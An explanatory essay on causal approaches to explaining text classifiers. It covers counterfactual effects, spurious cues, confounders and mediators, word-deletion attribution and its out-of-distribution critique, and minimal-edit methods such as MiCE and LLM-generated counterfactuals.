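# Finding which features of a text cause a classifier's output

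## What it means for a feature to cause a classifier's output

A text classifier maps a text to a label or a score. Classifiers are used to filter spam, rate how toxic comments are, and sort job applications. The term also covers a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, and a general language model asked for a decision, such as whether to interview an applicant. If the classifier is a function f and the text is x, the output f(x) is a label, probability or score.

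People who rely on a classifier's output often want to know what in the text caused it. A comment may get a high toxicity score because it contains an insult, or merely because it mentions a religion. A cue is any feature of a text that may influence the output. Some cues are words or phrases, and others are attributes, which are properties of a whole text such as its tone, its length or the gender of the applicant it describes. Many papers call attributes "concepts" or "treatments". Deleting the words that most obviously express an attribute may not remove it. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), whose method *CausaLM* measures the effect of attributes on classifiers, remark that a classifier could probably still tell which politician an article is about after someone had deleted the name.

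A cue's correlation with a label is not a reliable sign that the cue influences the classifier's output. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied classifiers trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They picked ten surface cues that each correlate with one of the three labels, then had a language model edit each cue out of real examples while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. If the classifier uses a cue, its probability for the associated label should fall when the cue is removed. Nine of the ten cues passed this test on BERT and six on RoBERTa, two widely used language models from 2018 and 2019. The combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second failed on both. Neither classifier relied on this cue, even though the odds of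 the associated label were about ten times higher with it than without it (an odds ratio of 10.01).

### Average and individual effects

A causal effect is a comparison between two states of the same thing. Let T be the target attribute, the one whose effect someone wants to measure, with T = 1 if the text has it and T = 0 if not. Let X(1) be the text as it would have been with the attribute and X(0) the text as it would have been without it. One of the two exists. The other is the counterfactual text, in which only the target attribute is different. The individual effect for that text is

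f(X(1)) − f(X(0))

and the average effect is the mean of this quantity over a population of texts:

E[f(X(1))] − E[f(X(0))].

Papers on classifiers often call the two effects the "individual causal concept effect" and the "causal concept effect". In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) write the average effect with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, as E[f(X) | do(T = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(T = 0)]. E[f(X) | T = 1] is the average output over texts that happen to have the attribute, whereas E[f(X) | do(T = 1)] is the average output after someone has given the attribute to every text, including those that would never have had it. Feder and colleagues illustrate the difference with political commentary. Columnists use harsher adjectives when they write about politicians from the other side, so articles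 with harsh adjectives also tend to be about particular politicians, and a sentiment classifier's low scores could come from the adjectives or the politicians.

A classifier can use a cue even if the cue's average effect is zero. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives an example in which two independent cues each take the value −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is their product. Moving the first cue from −1 to 1 changes the output by +2 when the second cue is 1 and by −2 when it is −1. These effects average to zero, although each one is large. The word "not" in a review behaves a little like this, since it lowers the score of "good" and raises the score of "terrible".

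All these definitions compare two outcomes, and in most sciences nobody can observe both. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forum post whose author displays a "woman" icon. We can count the likes the post received, but we can't observe how many it would have received without the icon. Anyone with access to a classifier can run it on any text, so both outputs are observable once both texts exist. (If the system samples its answers at random, f(x) can stand for the probability of an answer.) The counterfactual text is harder to obtain. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic texts, distinguishes this textual counterfactual from the prediction counterfactual, which takes only one more query once the text exists. As Gat and colleagues note, a true counterfactual text requires complete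 knowledge of the process that generated the original. Nobody has that knowledge for real texts, so every practical method uses an approximation.

A second, helpful peculiarity is that the output depends only on the text. In a drug trial without randomization, some unrecorded habit of the patients may affect both who takes the drug and who recovers. Nothing outside the text can affect a classifier's output in that way. The survey by Feder and colleagues describes a diagnostic classifier trained on records from several hospitals, each with its own writing style. The hospital can affect the prediction only through the words in the record. Every confounder is therefore in the text, where it can at least be inspected, though a text has too many attributes to list completely.

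One can study what causes a classifier's output while knowing very little about the world, because the program computes the output from its inputs, however the corresponding things outside the computer are related. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* about methods that divide credit for an output among the inputs, noting that the output is "not a property of the external world". In their example, a function returns its first input, and the second input always equals the first in the data. A method based on seeing (what can we infer about the output from the second input?) assigns half the credit to the second input, even though the function never uses it. A method based on setting assigns it none.

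### A worked example

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives every comment a score of 0.1 and adds 0.6 if the comment contains an insult. Identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "gay", do not affect the score. Suppose also that 50% of comments with an identity term contain an insult, compared with 10% of other comments.

The average score is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40 for comments with an identity term and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 for comments without one. An auditor who relied on this naive difference of 0.24 would report that the classifier is biased against certain groups, but the effect of identity terms is 0 by construction. Applying "do" confirms this. Suppose one comment in five contains an identity term, so that 18% of all comments contain an insult. Adding an identity term to every comment or removing them all doesn't change that 18%, so the average score is 0.208 in both cases.

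If the classifier did add 0.2 for an identity term, the naive difference would be 0.44 and the effect 0.2, so insults would still account for more than half of the apparent bias. Real classifiers may well respond to identity terms in this way. On CivilComments, a large collection of online comments with toxicity labels, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten cues that correlate with the label, six of which contain identity words. The outputs of both BERT and RoBERTa changed when an edit removed these cues. Where several cues occurred together, the edits removed them at once, so the measured drop is an upper bound on what each cue contributes. In a stricter test that removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT's output.

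The same arithmetic applies to any comparison of two texts. Let x be a text without the target attribute, x′ a text with it, and x(1) the counterfactual version of x. Then

f(x′) − f(x) = [f(x(1)) − f(x)] + [f(x′) − f(x(1))].

The first bracket is the individual effect of the target attribute on x. The second is the effect of the off-target differences, which are all the ways x′ differs from x apart from the target attribute. The equation always holds because f(x(1)) cancels, but without x(1) we can observe only the left side. For example, if a polite comment with no identity term scores 0.1 and an insulting one with an identity term scores 0.7, the difference is 0.6, of which the first bracket contributes 0 and the second 0.6. Over many random pairs, insults are 40 percentage points more common on one side, and 0.4 × 0.6 gives the 0.24 above.

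One can get a better x′ by rewriting x or by searching a collection for a similar text that has the attribute. Both methods leave something in the second bracket. *RATE* (2024), a method for explaining reward models, checks rewriting by reversing it. If a rewrite changed only the sentiment of a text, a second rewrite that changed the sentiment back should restore the original scores, but it did not. Even texts that researchers generate under controlled conditions can differ in unintended ways. In an example pair from Toker and colleagues, a job applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium while age, education and years of experience stay fixed. The new version also mentions opportunities to lead teams, which the original does not, and a classifier might well give it a higher score for that.

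Off-target differences don't bias an average effect if they raise the output as often as they lower it, and by the same amount. They can still distort an individual effect, because there is no averaging to cancel them out. Researchers also have some freedom in deciding which differences count as off-target. "More polite" could mean adding a "please" or dropping a complaint, and in *RATE* the wording of the rewriting instruction partly determines which attribute changes. Researchers who report an effect of politeness should therefore say which change they made.

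### The output and the correct label

The features that cause a classifier's output can differ from those that determine the correct label, which is the label a competent judge would give. The two are easy to confuse because both involve "cues that predict toxicity". A genuine cue helps determine the correct label, while a spurious cue predicts it without determining it. In the hospital example above, the diagnosis depends on the clinical facts, but formatting habits correlate with it because some hospitals see more of the disease. A classifier trained on those records may therefore put real weight on the formatting.

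The word "spurious" adds to the confusion, because a spurious cue can be a real cause of the classifier's output. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the example of tides and light at night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Formatting and diagnosis are spuriously correlated in this sense, but changing the formatting still changes the classifier's output. Auditors most want to catch cues of this kind.

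Researchers have disagreed about which cues to call spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) finds several definitions in use in language processing, with little consistency among them. The broadest comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. In the paper's ideal dataset, each label would be equally likely given any one word. The paper shows that ordinary human habits break this condition. If writers discard a fraction r of the negative examples containing "amazing" and draw again, the share of positive examples among texts with the word rises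 from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not lower that share.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested the proposal on a toy grammar. Its sentences have three parts: a food ("the pizza"), a linking phrase that may be negated ("was not") and a description ("too greasy"). The last two parts alone determine the sentiment label. Reviewers also happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, and a parameter α sets how strongly. If the food always appears under its own name, a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 75% when α is 0.5. The word "pizza" then predicts the label but doesn't cause it, since swapping in "sushi" in any given sentence leaves the label unchanged. If negated and plain linking phrases are equally common in positive and in negative reviews, neither the linking phrase nor the description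 predicts the label on its own, although both cause it, since changing either one flips it.

Eisenstein concludes that correlated words are nearly unavoidable in language, and that one can tell which of them are a threat only by knowing the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing kinds of correlated words. They ask how likely the label is to change if a word is replaced (the probability of necessity), and how likely adding the word is to produce the label in a text that lacks both (the probability of sufficiency). The film title "Titanic" scores low on both for positive sentiment, and a good classifier should not react to it. "Not" is seldom sufficient but often necessary, and even a perfect reader has to rely on it. This makes "Titanic" a spurious cue in the sense used above and "not" a genuine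 one, though a classifier can still misuse "not" by calling every review that contains it negative and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

Eisenstein and Joshi's group seem to have the better argument when the aim is to find harmful cues, because a rule that flags both "amazing" and "pizza" doesn't help decide which to remove. The correlation test is still useful as an easy first filter. In Eisenstein's analysis, a cue must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation alone is not enough. Necessity and sufficiency also apply to a classifier's output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines a "but-for" cause of an output as a feature without which the output would have been different, and observes that even in a simple linear model, there may be no single feature that is sufficient for the output. Unlike deciding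 whether a cue is spurious, finding what caused an output requires no judgment about the meaning of the task, because one can change the text and query the classifier.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Changing the text raises the question of what else may change with it. A small causal graph helps, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. The following one simplifies the graph that Toker and colleagues use to generate synthetic CVs:

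- gender → education
- age → education
- age → work experience
- education → work experience
- gender, age, education and work experience → text → output

The arrows reflect the designers' assumptions, loosely guided by US labor statistics, and they need not be true of real applicants.

If education is the target attribute, age is a confounder because it is correlated with education in the data and influences the output, but education does not change it. Older applicants in this graph have more education and more years of work, so a plain comparison of graduates with non-graduates includes some of the effect of age. Work experience is partly a mediator, an attribute that the target attribute changes and that in turn influences the output. Gat and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to hold confounders fixed and let mediators change with the target attribute.

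A collider is a variable that two others both influence, as gender and age both influence education in this graph. Gender and age are unrelated among all applicants, but they become related among applicants with the same education. Being male and being older both raise education in the graph, so women with a master's degree tend to be older than men with one. Someone who compares men and women with equal degrees is therefore comparing men with women who are older on average, and has to hold age fixed as well. Selecting on the output causes a similar problem. Among CVs that a classifier has already shortlisted, attributes that each help an applicant tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated among all CVs.

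Suppose the target attribute is gender. Its total effect is the change in output when gender changes along with everything it influences, so a CV rewritten from a woman's to a man's may also have a different degree and work history. Its direct effect is the change in output when gender changes but education and work experience stay the same. If a classifier scores only degrees and years of work, gender has no direct effect but still has a total effect through them. Which effect to measure depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether the system treats two otherwise identical applicants differently needs the direct effect, while someone asking how much worse women fare under the system because of their gender, through any channel, needs the total effect. If a study doesn't state whether the work history was allowed to change, readers can't tell which effect it measured.

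The choice affects how to read published numbers. Toker and colleagues measured how much the output of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, changed when gender changed in their CVs, summing the absolute changes over three hiring labels. They got 0.208, compared with 0.369 for the simulated hiring label itself. They explain such low sensitivity to demographic attributes by the training that developers added to reduce bias. That may be right, but their counterfactual CVs also include the changes in education and experience that result from changing gender. The figure is therefore a total effect, and a model that doesn't react to gender itself could still produce it.

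Feder and colleagues report in their survey that some scholars doubt whether this kind of intervention is possible for attributes like race. One proposal is to study observable stand-ins, such as names. This makes the edit well defined but narrows the question.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran their procedure on film reviews and found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, with average odds ratios of about 5. None of the thirteen words they could test had a detectable effect on BERT's output. They treat this result as expected because sentiment words are how the label shows up in the text. A simpler explanation is that their edits have to preserve the label, so an edit that removes "brilliant" must leave the review just as favorable, most likely by putting other praise in its place. The review's sentiment is a mediator here, and the edit holds it fixed, so the test measures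 only the direct effect of one particular word. A direct effect near zero is compatible with a classifier that relies almost entirely on words of praise and blame.

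## Deleting or replacing single words

The simplest way to find out whether a word influences an output is to delete it and query the classifier again. If x₋ᵢ is the text x without its i-th word, the word's score is

f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ).

The leave-one-out method deletes each word in turn and measures how the classifier's output changes. It takes n + 1 queries for a text of n words and doesn't require access to the classifier's internals. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applies a version of it to sentiment classifiers, recording how much each deletion changes the probability of the correct label. Some deletions raised that probability. The largest increase came from deleting "revelatory" from a negative review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance.

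### What stands in the gap

Deleting a word leaves a gap, and the way researchers fill it determines what the difference in outputs means.

| What takes the word's place | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so that later words move up | The effect of a shorter text, including any damage to its grammar |
| A placeholder, such as a mask token or a vector of zeros | The effect of swapping the word for a symbol that the classifier may never have met in training |
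| The same word, hidden from the model's attention | The effect of ignoring the word while all others keep their positions |
| The words a language model proposes, averaged by their probability | The effect of this word compared with what would usually stand there |
| Every word of the same part of speech, one at a time | The share of alternatives that would change the label |

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) introduced the option of hiding a word from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other words as it processes each one. *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words* (Kumar, Dixit and Shah, 2021) introduced measuring the share of alternative words that change the label. In one example from the paper, a classifier rates "he played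 a homosexual character" as negative, but would rate it as positive if "straight" replaced "homosexual".

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argued for averaging with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rated positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, although a comma carries no sentiment. They let BERT propose words for the gap instead, and compared f(x) with

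Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x with w in the gap),

where the sum runs over the proposed words w. Putting "not" in the gap lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the average.

Averaging and deletion often give different scores. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" makes little difference because the rest is still negative. Averaging gives the word a high score because replacing it with "beautiful" or "sweet" makes the classifier predict a positive review. Across datasets, the scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.60 for sentence pairs like those in MNLI, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judgments of grammar. The correlation for grammar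 may be low because deleting almost any word can make a sentence ungrammatical.

Averaging has its own flaw, which is that predictable words score close to zero whatever the classifier does with them. If the language model gives the original word a probability of p, the word's score equals (1 − p) times the difference between f(x) and the average output for the other candidates. In *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021), BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 before "air balloons", which caps its score at 0.0003. The score stayed near zero even when the researchers randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. BERT predicted the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time on their three datasets, so the problem is common. It comes from the difference between seeing and setting that Janzing and colleagues describe. A word that is predictable from its context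 adds no information, but the classifier may still depend on it.

### Redundant and interacting words

Deleting words one at a time can make important words seem irrelevant. Suppose a classifier scores a review 0.9 for negativity if it contains "awful", "boring" or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the output at 0.9, so each word gets an importance score of 0, even though deleting both lowers the output by 0.7.

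Negation causes a different error. Suppose another classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive if it contains "not bad", 0.1 if it contains "bad" without "not", and 0.5 if it contains "not" without "bad" or neither word. Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the output by 0.6, so "not" looks like strong praise, although it has no effect without "bad". Deleting "bad" instead lowers the output by 0.2, so "bad" looks like mild praise.

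Deleting the two words together exposes both problems. For words a and b, one can compute

f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither),

which is zero if the two effects simply add up. It is −0.7 for "awful" and "boring", and +0.6 for "not" and "bad". A text of 300 words has 44,850 pairs, though, and larger groups of words can interact too. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, averages a word's effect over subsets of the other words. It would give "awful" and "boring" 0.35 each, "not" 0.3 and "bad" −0.1, which at least has the right sign. A text of 20 words already has more than a million subsets, so in practice people test a sample of them. LIME, a similar method from 2016, deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs.

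Removing sets of words does not settle which words a classifier uses. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to get the answer "more 8s", so a search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the output returns one 8, even though the model counts them all. Hase and colleagues reply that the search found what it was designed to find, and that anyone who dislikes the result should define "use" more precisely. That seems right, but the auditor still has to choose the definition.

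### The objection that texts with gaps are abnormal

Deleting several words at once also makes the text stranger. Many researchers had worried that classifiers behave erratically on such texts, which are "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. An earlier version of the objection was that nobody can tell whether a fall in performance comes from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues found this too weak. For a given classifier, they point out, the cause is not in doubt, because someone replaced the words and the output changed. Their own argument runs as follows:

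1. People expect a word's importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data about that word as evidence.
2. They do not expect it to reflect the random starting weights or the designer's choice of training settings.
3. Texts with gaps are unlike the training data, which may not contain a single mask token.
4. The classifier has learned nothing about such texts, so the starting weights and settings have a large influence on its output for them.
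5. Importance scores therefore tell people something other than what they take them to mean.

Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, so each word's score is f(word) minus the classifier's output for that token. The classifier never saw the mask token in training, so this output depends on the random seed. If it is 0.9, "wonderful" (f = 0.95) scores 0.05 and "dreadful" (f = 0.05) scores −0.85. If another seed makes it 0.1, the scores are 0.85 and −0.05, and the two words appear to have swapped importance.

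The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and how far that premise holds depends on the size of the gap. A review that has lost one word in twenty is much closer to the training data than a lone mask token. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that importance scores can favor particular words or positions because of the random seed, as well as the scoring method and the type of model. Its examples use gradients, which estimate the effect of tiny changes to the input, so they support the premise only indirectly. The first two premises matter to an auditor who wants to know how a word affects the output in ordinary texts, because the strangeness of the gap is then an off-target difference. Someone who wants to know how the classifier treats damaged texts can ignore them.

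Hase and colleagues measured how abnormal the gaps are by training BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each, on film reviews and on sentence pairs. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), filled the gaps in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with mask tokens and hidden attention. With BERT on film reviews, vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over proposed words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

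That last result is surprising, since averaging is meant to keep texts natural. Accuracy may be a poor measure of strangeness here, because a fluent replacement can change what a review means, especially when most of the words are guesses. The comparison was also uneven. The researchers took a majority vote over ten random sets of gaps for the other four methods, but used only one set for averaging because it is slow.

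### Training on gaps, and the replies

Hase and colleagues propose getting the classifier used to gaps during training. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps the label but only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This improved accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The choice of filler then made almost no difference. The training also changed importance scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, removing the words picked by their best search method lowered an ordinary classifier's confidence by 72.8 points, compared with 47.8 for one trained on gaps. Much of the 72.8-point drop may therefore come from the strangeness of the input, though these are two different classifiers.

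The main limit of this remedy is that the retrained classifier differs from the original. The remedy works for a developer who is willing to deploy the retrained classifier, but an auditor learns little from it about a system that someone else has already trained. A classifier trained on texts with missing words also learns to guess from the words that remain, so it may give predictable words low scores, just as averaging does.

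Pham and colleagues questioned whether single deletions need a remedy. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.52 points on film reviews, 4.92 on sentence pairs and 1.10 on long reading-comprehension texts. LIME's samples, which lack about half their tokens, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. This is good evidence that the objection applies mainly when many tokens are missing. It does not rule out a problem with single deletions, because accuracy changes only when predicted labels do. The padding token that replaced Kim's comma moved the output by 0.089 without changing the label, and an importance score would include that whole shift.

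They also found that the usual tests of importance scores favor whichever method handles removed words the same way the test does. These tests remove the top-scoring words and measure how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Leave-one-out scored better when the test deleted words, and averaging scored better when BERT replaced them. In a third test, they deleted the top 10% of words and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with words chosen by leave-one-out and to 76.2% with words chosen by averaging, so leave-one-out was slightly better. The two methods did not differ significantly at 20% or 30%.

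Later work extends the idea of training on texts with missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch, without losing accuracy on unmasked texts across 16 datasets. They also checked statistically that masked texts were no longer abnormal inputs for the model. Leave-one-out then scored 51.6 in a faithfulness test on film reviews, against 31.8 for the best gradient method. But that test also masks words, so the bias that Pham's group found may explain some of the lead. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train a stand-in model on texts with random words missing and limit how much the test removes. They report that without such precautions, the usual test sometimes ranks random scores above correct ones.

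### Recent language models

Auditors often have access to large language models only through a paid interface, so they cannot retrain them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) note that deleting words also creates unfamiliar inputs for text-generating models, which learn by predicting the next word. They test importance scores with fluent rewritten texts instead of deleting words.

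Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. Gaps in a text tend to push predictions toward one answer, and they measure this skew by comparing how often each answer occurs with and without gaps. They then fit a linear correction, Wz + b, to the model's raw answer scores z, so that its answer on a text with gaps matches its answer on the complete text. On medical data that included exam questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, this often worked as well as retraining or better. The method requires the raw scores, which some companies do not provide. The correction is also fitted to restore the original answer even when the missing words determined it, so it could remove real effects along with the skew. The researchers' evidence that importance scores improve comes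 from brain scans; for text, they show only that the skew shrinks.

Asking the model which words mattered takes fewer calls than LIME or SHAP, which need 100 to 1,000 per text according to *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In that study, GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B, both from 2024, classified 100 reviews from each of three datasets and named the most important words. In one condition the model just listed the words. In two others it first wrote a minimally edited review with the opposite label, then either chose the words with both versions in view or revised an earlier list. To score a list, the researchers masked the named words, asked the same model to fill the gaps in a way that reversed the sentiment, and counted how often its classification flipped.

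Models chose words slightly better when they saw an edited version of the text. When GPT-4o named one word per film sentence, the flip rate was 0.62 with a plain request, 0.69 when it saw both versions before choosing, and 0.65 when it revised its list. When LLaMA3-70B named five words per long review, the corresponding rates were 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80. Short product reviews showed little or no gain, and revising sometimes made the list worse. With 100 reviews per dataset, a difference of 0.07 is seven reviews, so the smaller gains could easily be chance.

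The bigger problem is that the flip rate measures whether new words in those places can reverse the decision, not whether the original words caused it. The study has no baseline showing how often replacing randomly chosen words would also reverse the decision. In Kim's example, replacing a comma with "not" takes the output from 0.979 to 0.457, so by this measure the comma would count as having decided the label.

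## The smallest edit that changes the decision

An auditor can also pick another label and look for a minimal edit, the smallest change to the text that makes the classifier give that label. The earliest method listed in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) dates from 2014 and could only delete words. Later methods also replace and insert words, so the edited text can read normally, without gaps.

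A minimal edit can serve as a contrastive explanation, which explains why the classifier gave one label rather than another. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, illustrate this with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" The answer is the drawer rather than the bed because the pillow case is not in use, and deleting "not" makes the bed the right answer. The answer is the drawer rather than the laundry hamper because the pillow case is clean, and changing "clean" to "dirty" makes the hamper the right answer. The explanation depends on the contrast label, even though the original text and its label stay the same. A classifier with two labels has only one possible contrast, but with a news classifier that has four topics, the auditor has to specify which alternative the explanation is about.

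Some contrastive explanations don't involve an edit. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes explaining why a model chose one answer instead of another from showing how to change the input to make the other more likely. Importance scores can explain the choice by measuring how much each word favors one answer over the other.

If the classifier gives text x the label p, and q is the contrast label, the minimal edit is the text x′ that minimizes

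d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = q,

where d is some measure of distance, such as the number of changed words. To measure an average effect, a researcher fixes the change (adding an insult, say) and observes the output over many texts. Here the researcher fixes the output and searches for the change, and the result is an edited version of one text. It says little about the size of any effect. An edit that lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label, and so does one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.01.

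### How MiCE finds an edit

Ross and colleagues tested their method, MiCE, on classifiers built on RoBERTa. The classifiers labeled film reviews as positive or negative, sorted newsgroup posts into six topics, and answered multiple-choice questions about passages. The contrast label was always the classifier's second choice. MiCE works as follows:

1. **Training the editor.** The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. For each training text, MiCE hides 20% to 55% of the tokens, picking those with the largest gradients, where a tiny change would most affect the classifier's score for the label. It then puts the label in front of the text and trains T5 to restore what is missing. T5 thereby learns what to write in a gap if the text is to have a given label.
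2. **Choosing where to edit.** For the text that needs explaining, MiCE again hides the tokens with the largest gradients, but now puts the contrast label in front.
3. **Searching for a small change.** T5 writes 15 versions of the missing passages, and the classifier labels each one. MiCE runs a binary search over the share of tokens to hide, from 0% to 55%, to find a share that is just large enough. If nothing flips the label, it keeps the three most promising versions and edits them further, for up to three rounds.

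The flip rate is the share of texts for which the method finds an edit that produces the contrast label. Minimality is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original, so lower is better. MiCE had a flip rate of 100% and a minimality of 0.173 on film reviews, 99.2% and 0.261 on newsgroup posts, and 91.5% and 0.331 on the reading questions. A typical review had about 230 tokens, so the average edit changed around 40 of them.

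On film reviews, the flip rate differs little between good and bad methods. An editor without the special training still flipped 99.5% of the labels, but its edits were twice as large (0.360). An editor trained by hiding random tokens flipped 100%, with an edit size of 0.257. Keeping edits small also has drawbacks. *CREST* (2023), which introduced a later method, tested MiCE without its search for a small change. The resulting edits flipped labels more reliably and were more varied, but they were less fluent and further from the original.

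Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal. In a strictly minimal edit, no part would flip the label by itself. Checking every part would take too long, since editing a single review already took about 15 seconds.

Some edits still suggested what the classifier relies on. One review praised a war film at length and ended with "7/10". Changing this to "4/10" made the classifier label the review negative, although the praise remained. To check whether this pattern was common, the researchers took 902 reviews with very small edits and counted which tokens MiCE removed more often than their frequency would predict. When the contrast label was negative, the top five included "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9". This is good evidence that the classifier relies on ratings, but the counts also reflect the editor, which was trained on the same reviews and had learned that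 ratings go with labels. Changing the rating in every review that has one would be a more direct test.

### Edits by people and by prompted language models

Some researchers have asked people to make the edits. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers $0.65 per review to make positive film reviews negative and vice versa. The workers had to keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes, and they spent about five minutes on each one. Besides swapping adjectives, they put words in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, changed ratings, and turned facts into hopes, for example by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" in a description of the setting.

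Unlike a MiCE edit, which changes the classifier's output, these edits change the correct label, so they show which cues are genuine. One can then check whether a classifier responds to those cues. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 of the original reviews got 80.0% of original test reviews right but 51.0% of the edited ones, which is about chance. It had put weight on words like "romantic" and "horror", which the workers had no reason to change. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%.

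Two workers edited each review, and they mostly changed different places. On average, both workers changed 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. This overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

Ross and colleagues took 76 reviews for which a person's edit had also flipped their classifier, and found that MiCE had changed only 29.8% of the words that the person changed. This is weak evidence that the classifier relies on different words than people do, because two people following the same instructions also agree little on which words to change, although the two overlap figures have different denominators and so are not directly comparable. The low overlap may just mean that most reviews have several edits that work.

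By 2023, language models could write such edits without special training. In *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023) used three prompts. In the first, they gave the language model a text and the classifier's label and asked for the underlying features behind the label, such as tone or ambiguity. In the second, they asked which words expressed those features, and in the third, they asked the model to change as few of those words as possible to change the label. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and they used 250 texts from each of three datasets.

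GPT-4's edits flipped 98.0% of the classifier's labels on film reviews, 84.8% on news topics and 70.4% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. GPT-3.5's edits flipped 86.4%, 36.7% and 34.1%, and its rate on film reviews fell to 59.2% without the first two prompts. GPT-4's high rate came partly from heavier editing. On film reviews, the older text-davinci-003 flipped almost as many labels (97.2%) with an average distance of 0.237 from the original, compared with 0.415 for GPT-4.

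In this method, the language model edits the text without querying the classifier. It changes the features it associates with a positive review, and these edits usually change the classifier's output as intended. But if the classifier also relied on an odd cue, such as formatting, the method could miss it. MiCE is less likely to miss such a cue because it uses the classifier's gradients to choose where to edit, but it requires access to those gradients.

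### Checking the edit and trying again

One improvement is to show the language model how the classifier labeled its edit. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, January 2026) introduced a method called iFlip, in which a language model writes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label is not the intended one, the language model gets feedback and revises the edit. The process stops at the first success. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words from a method such as SHAP or LIME, or the language model's own written critique.

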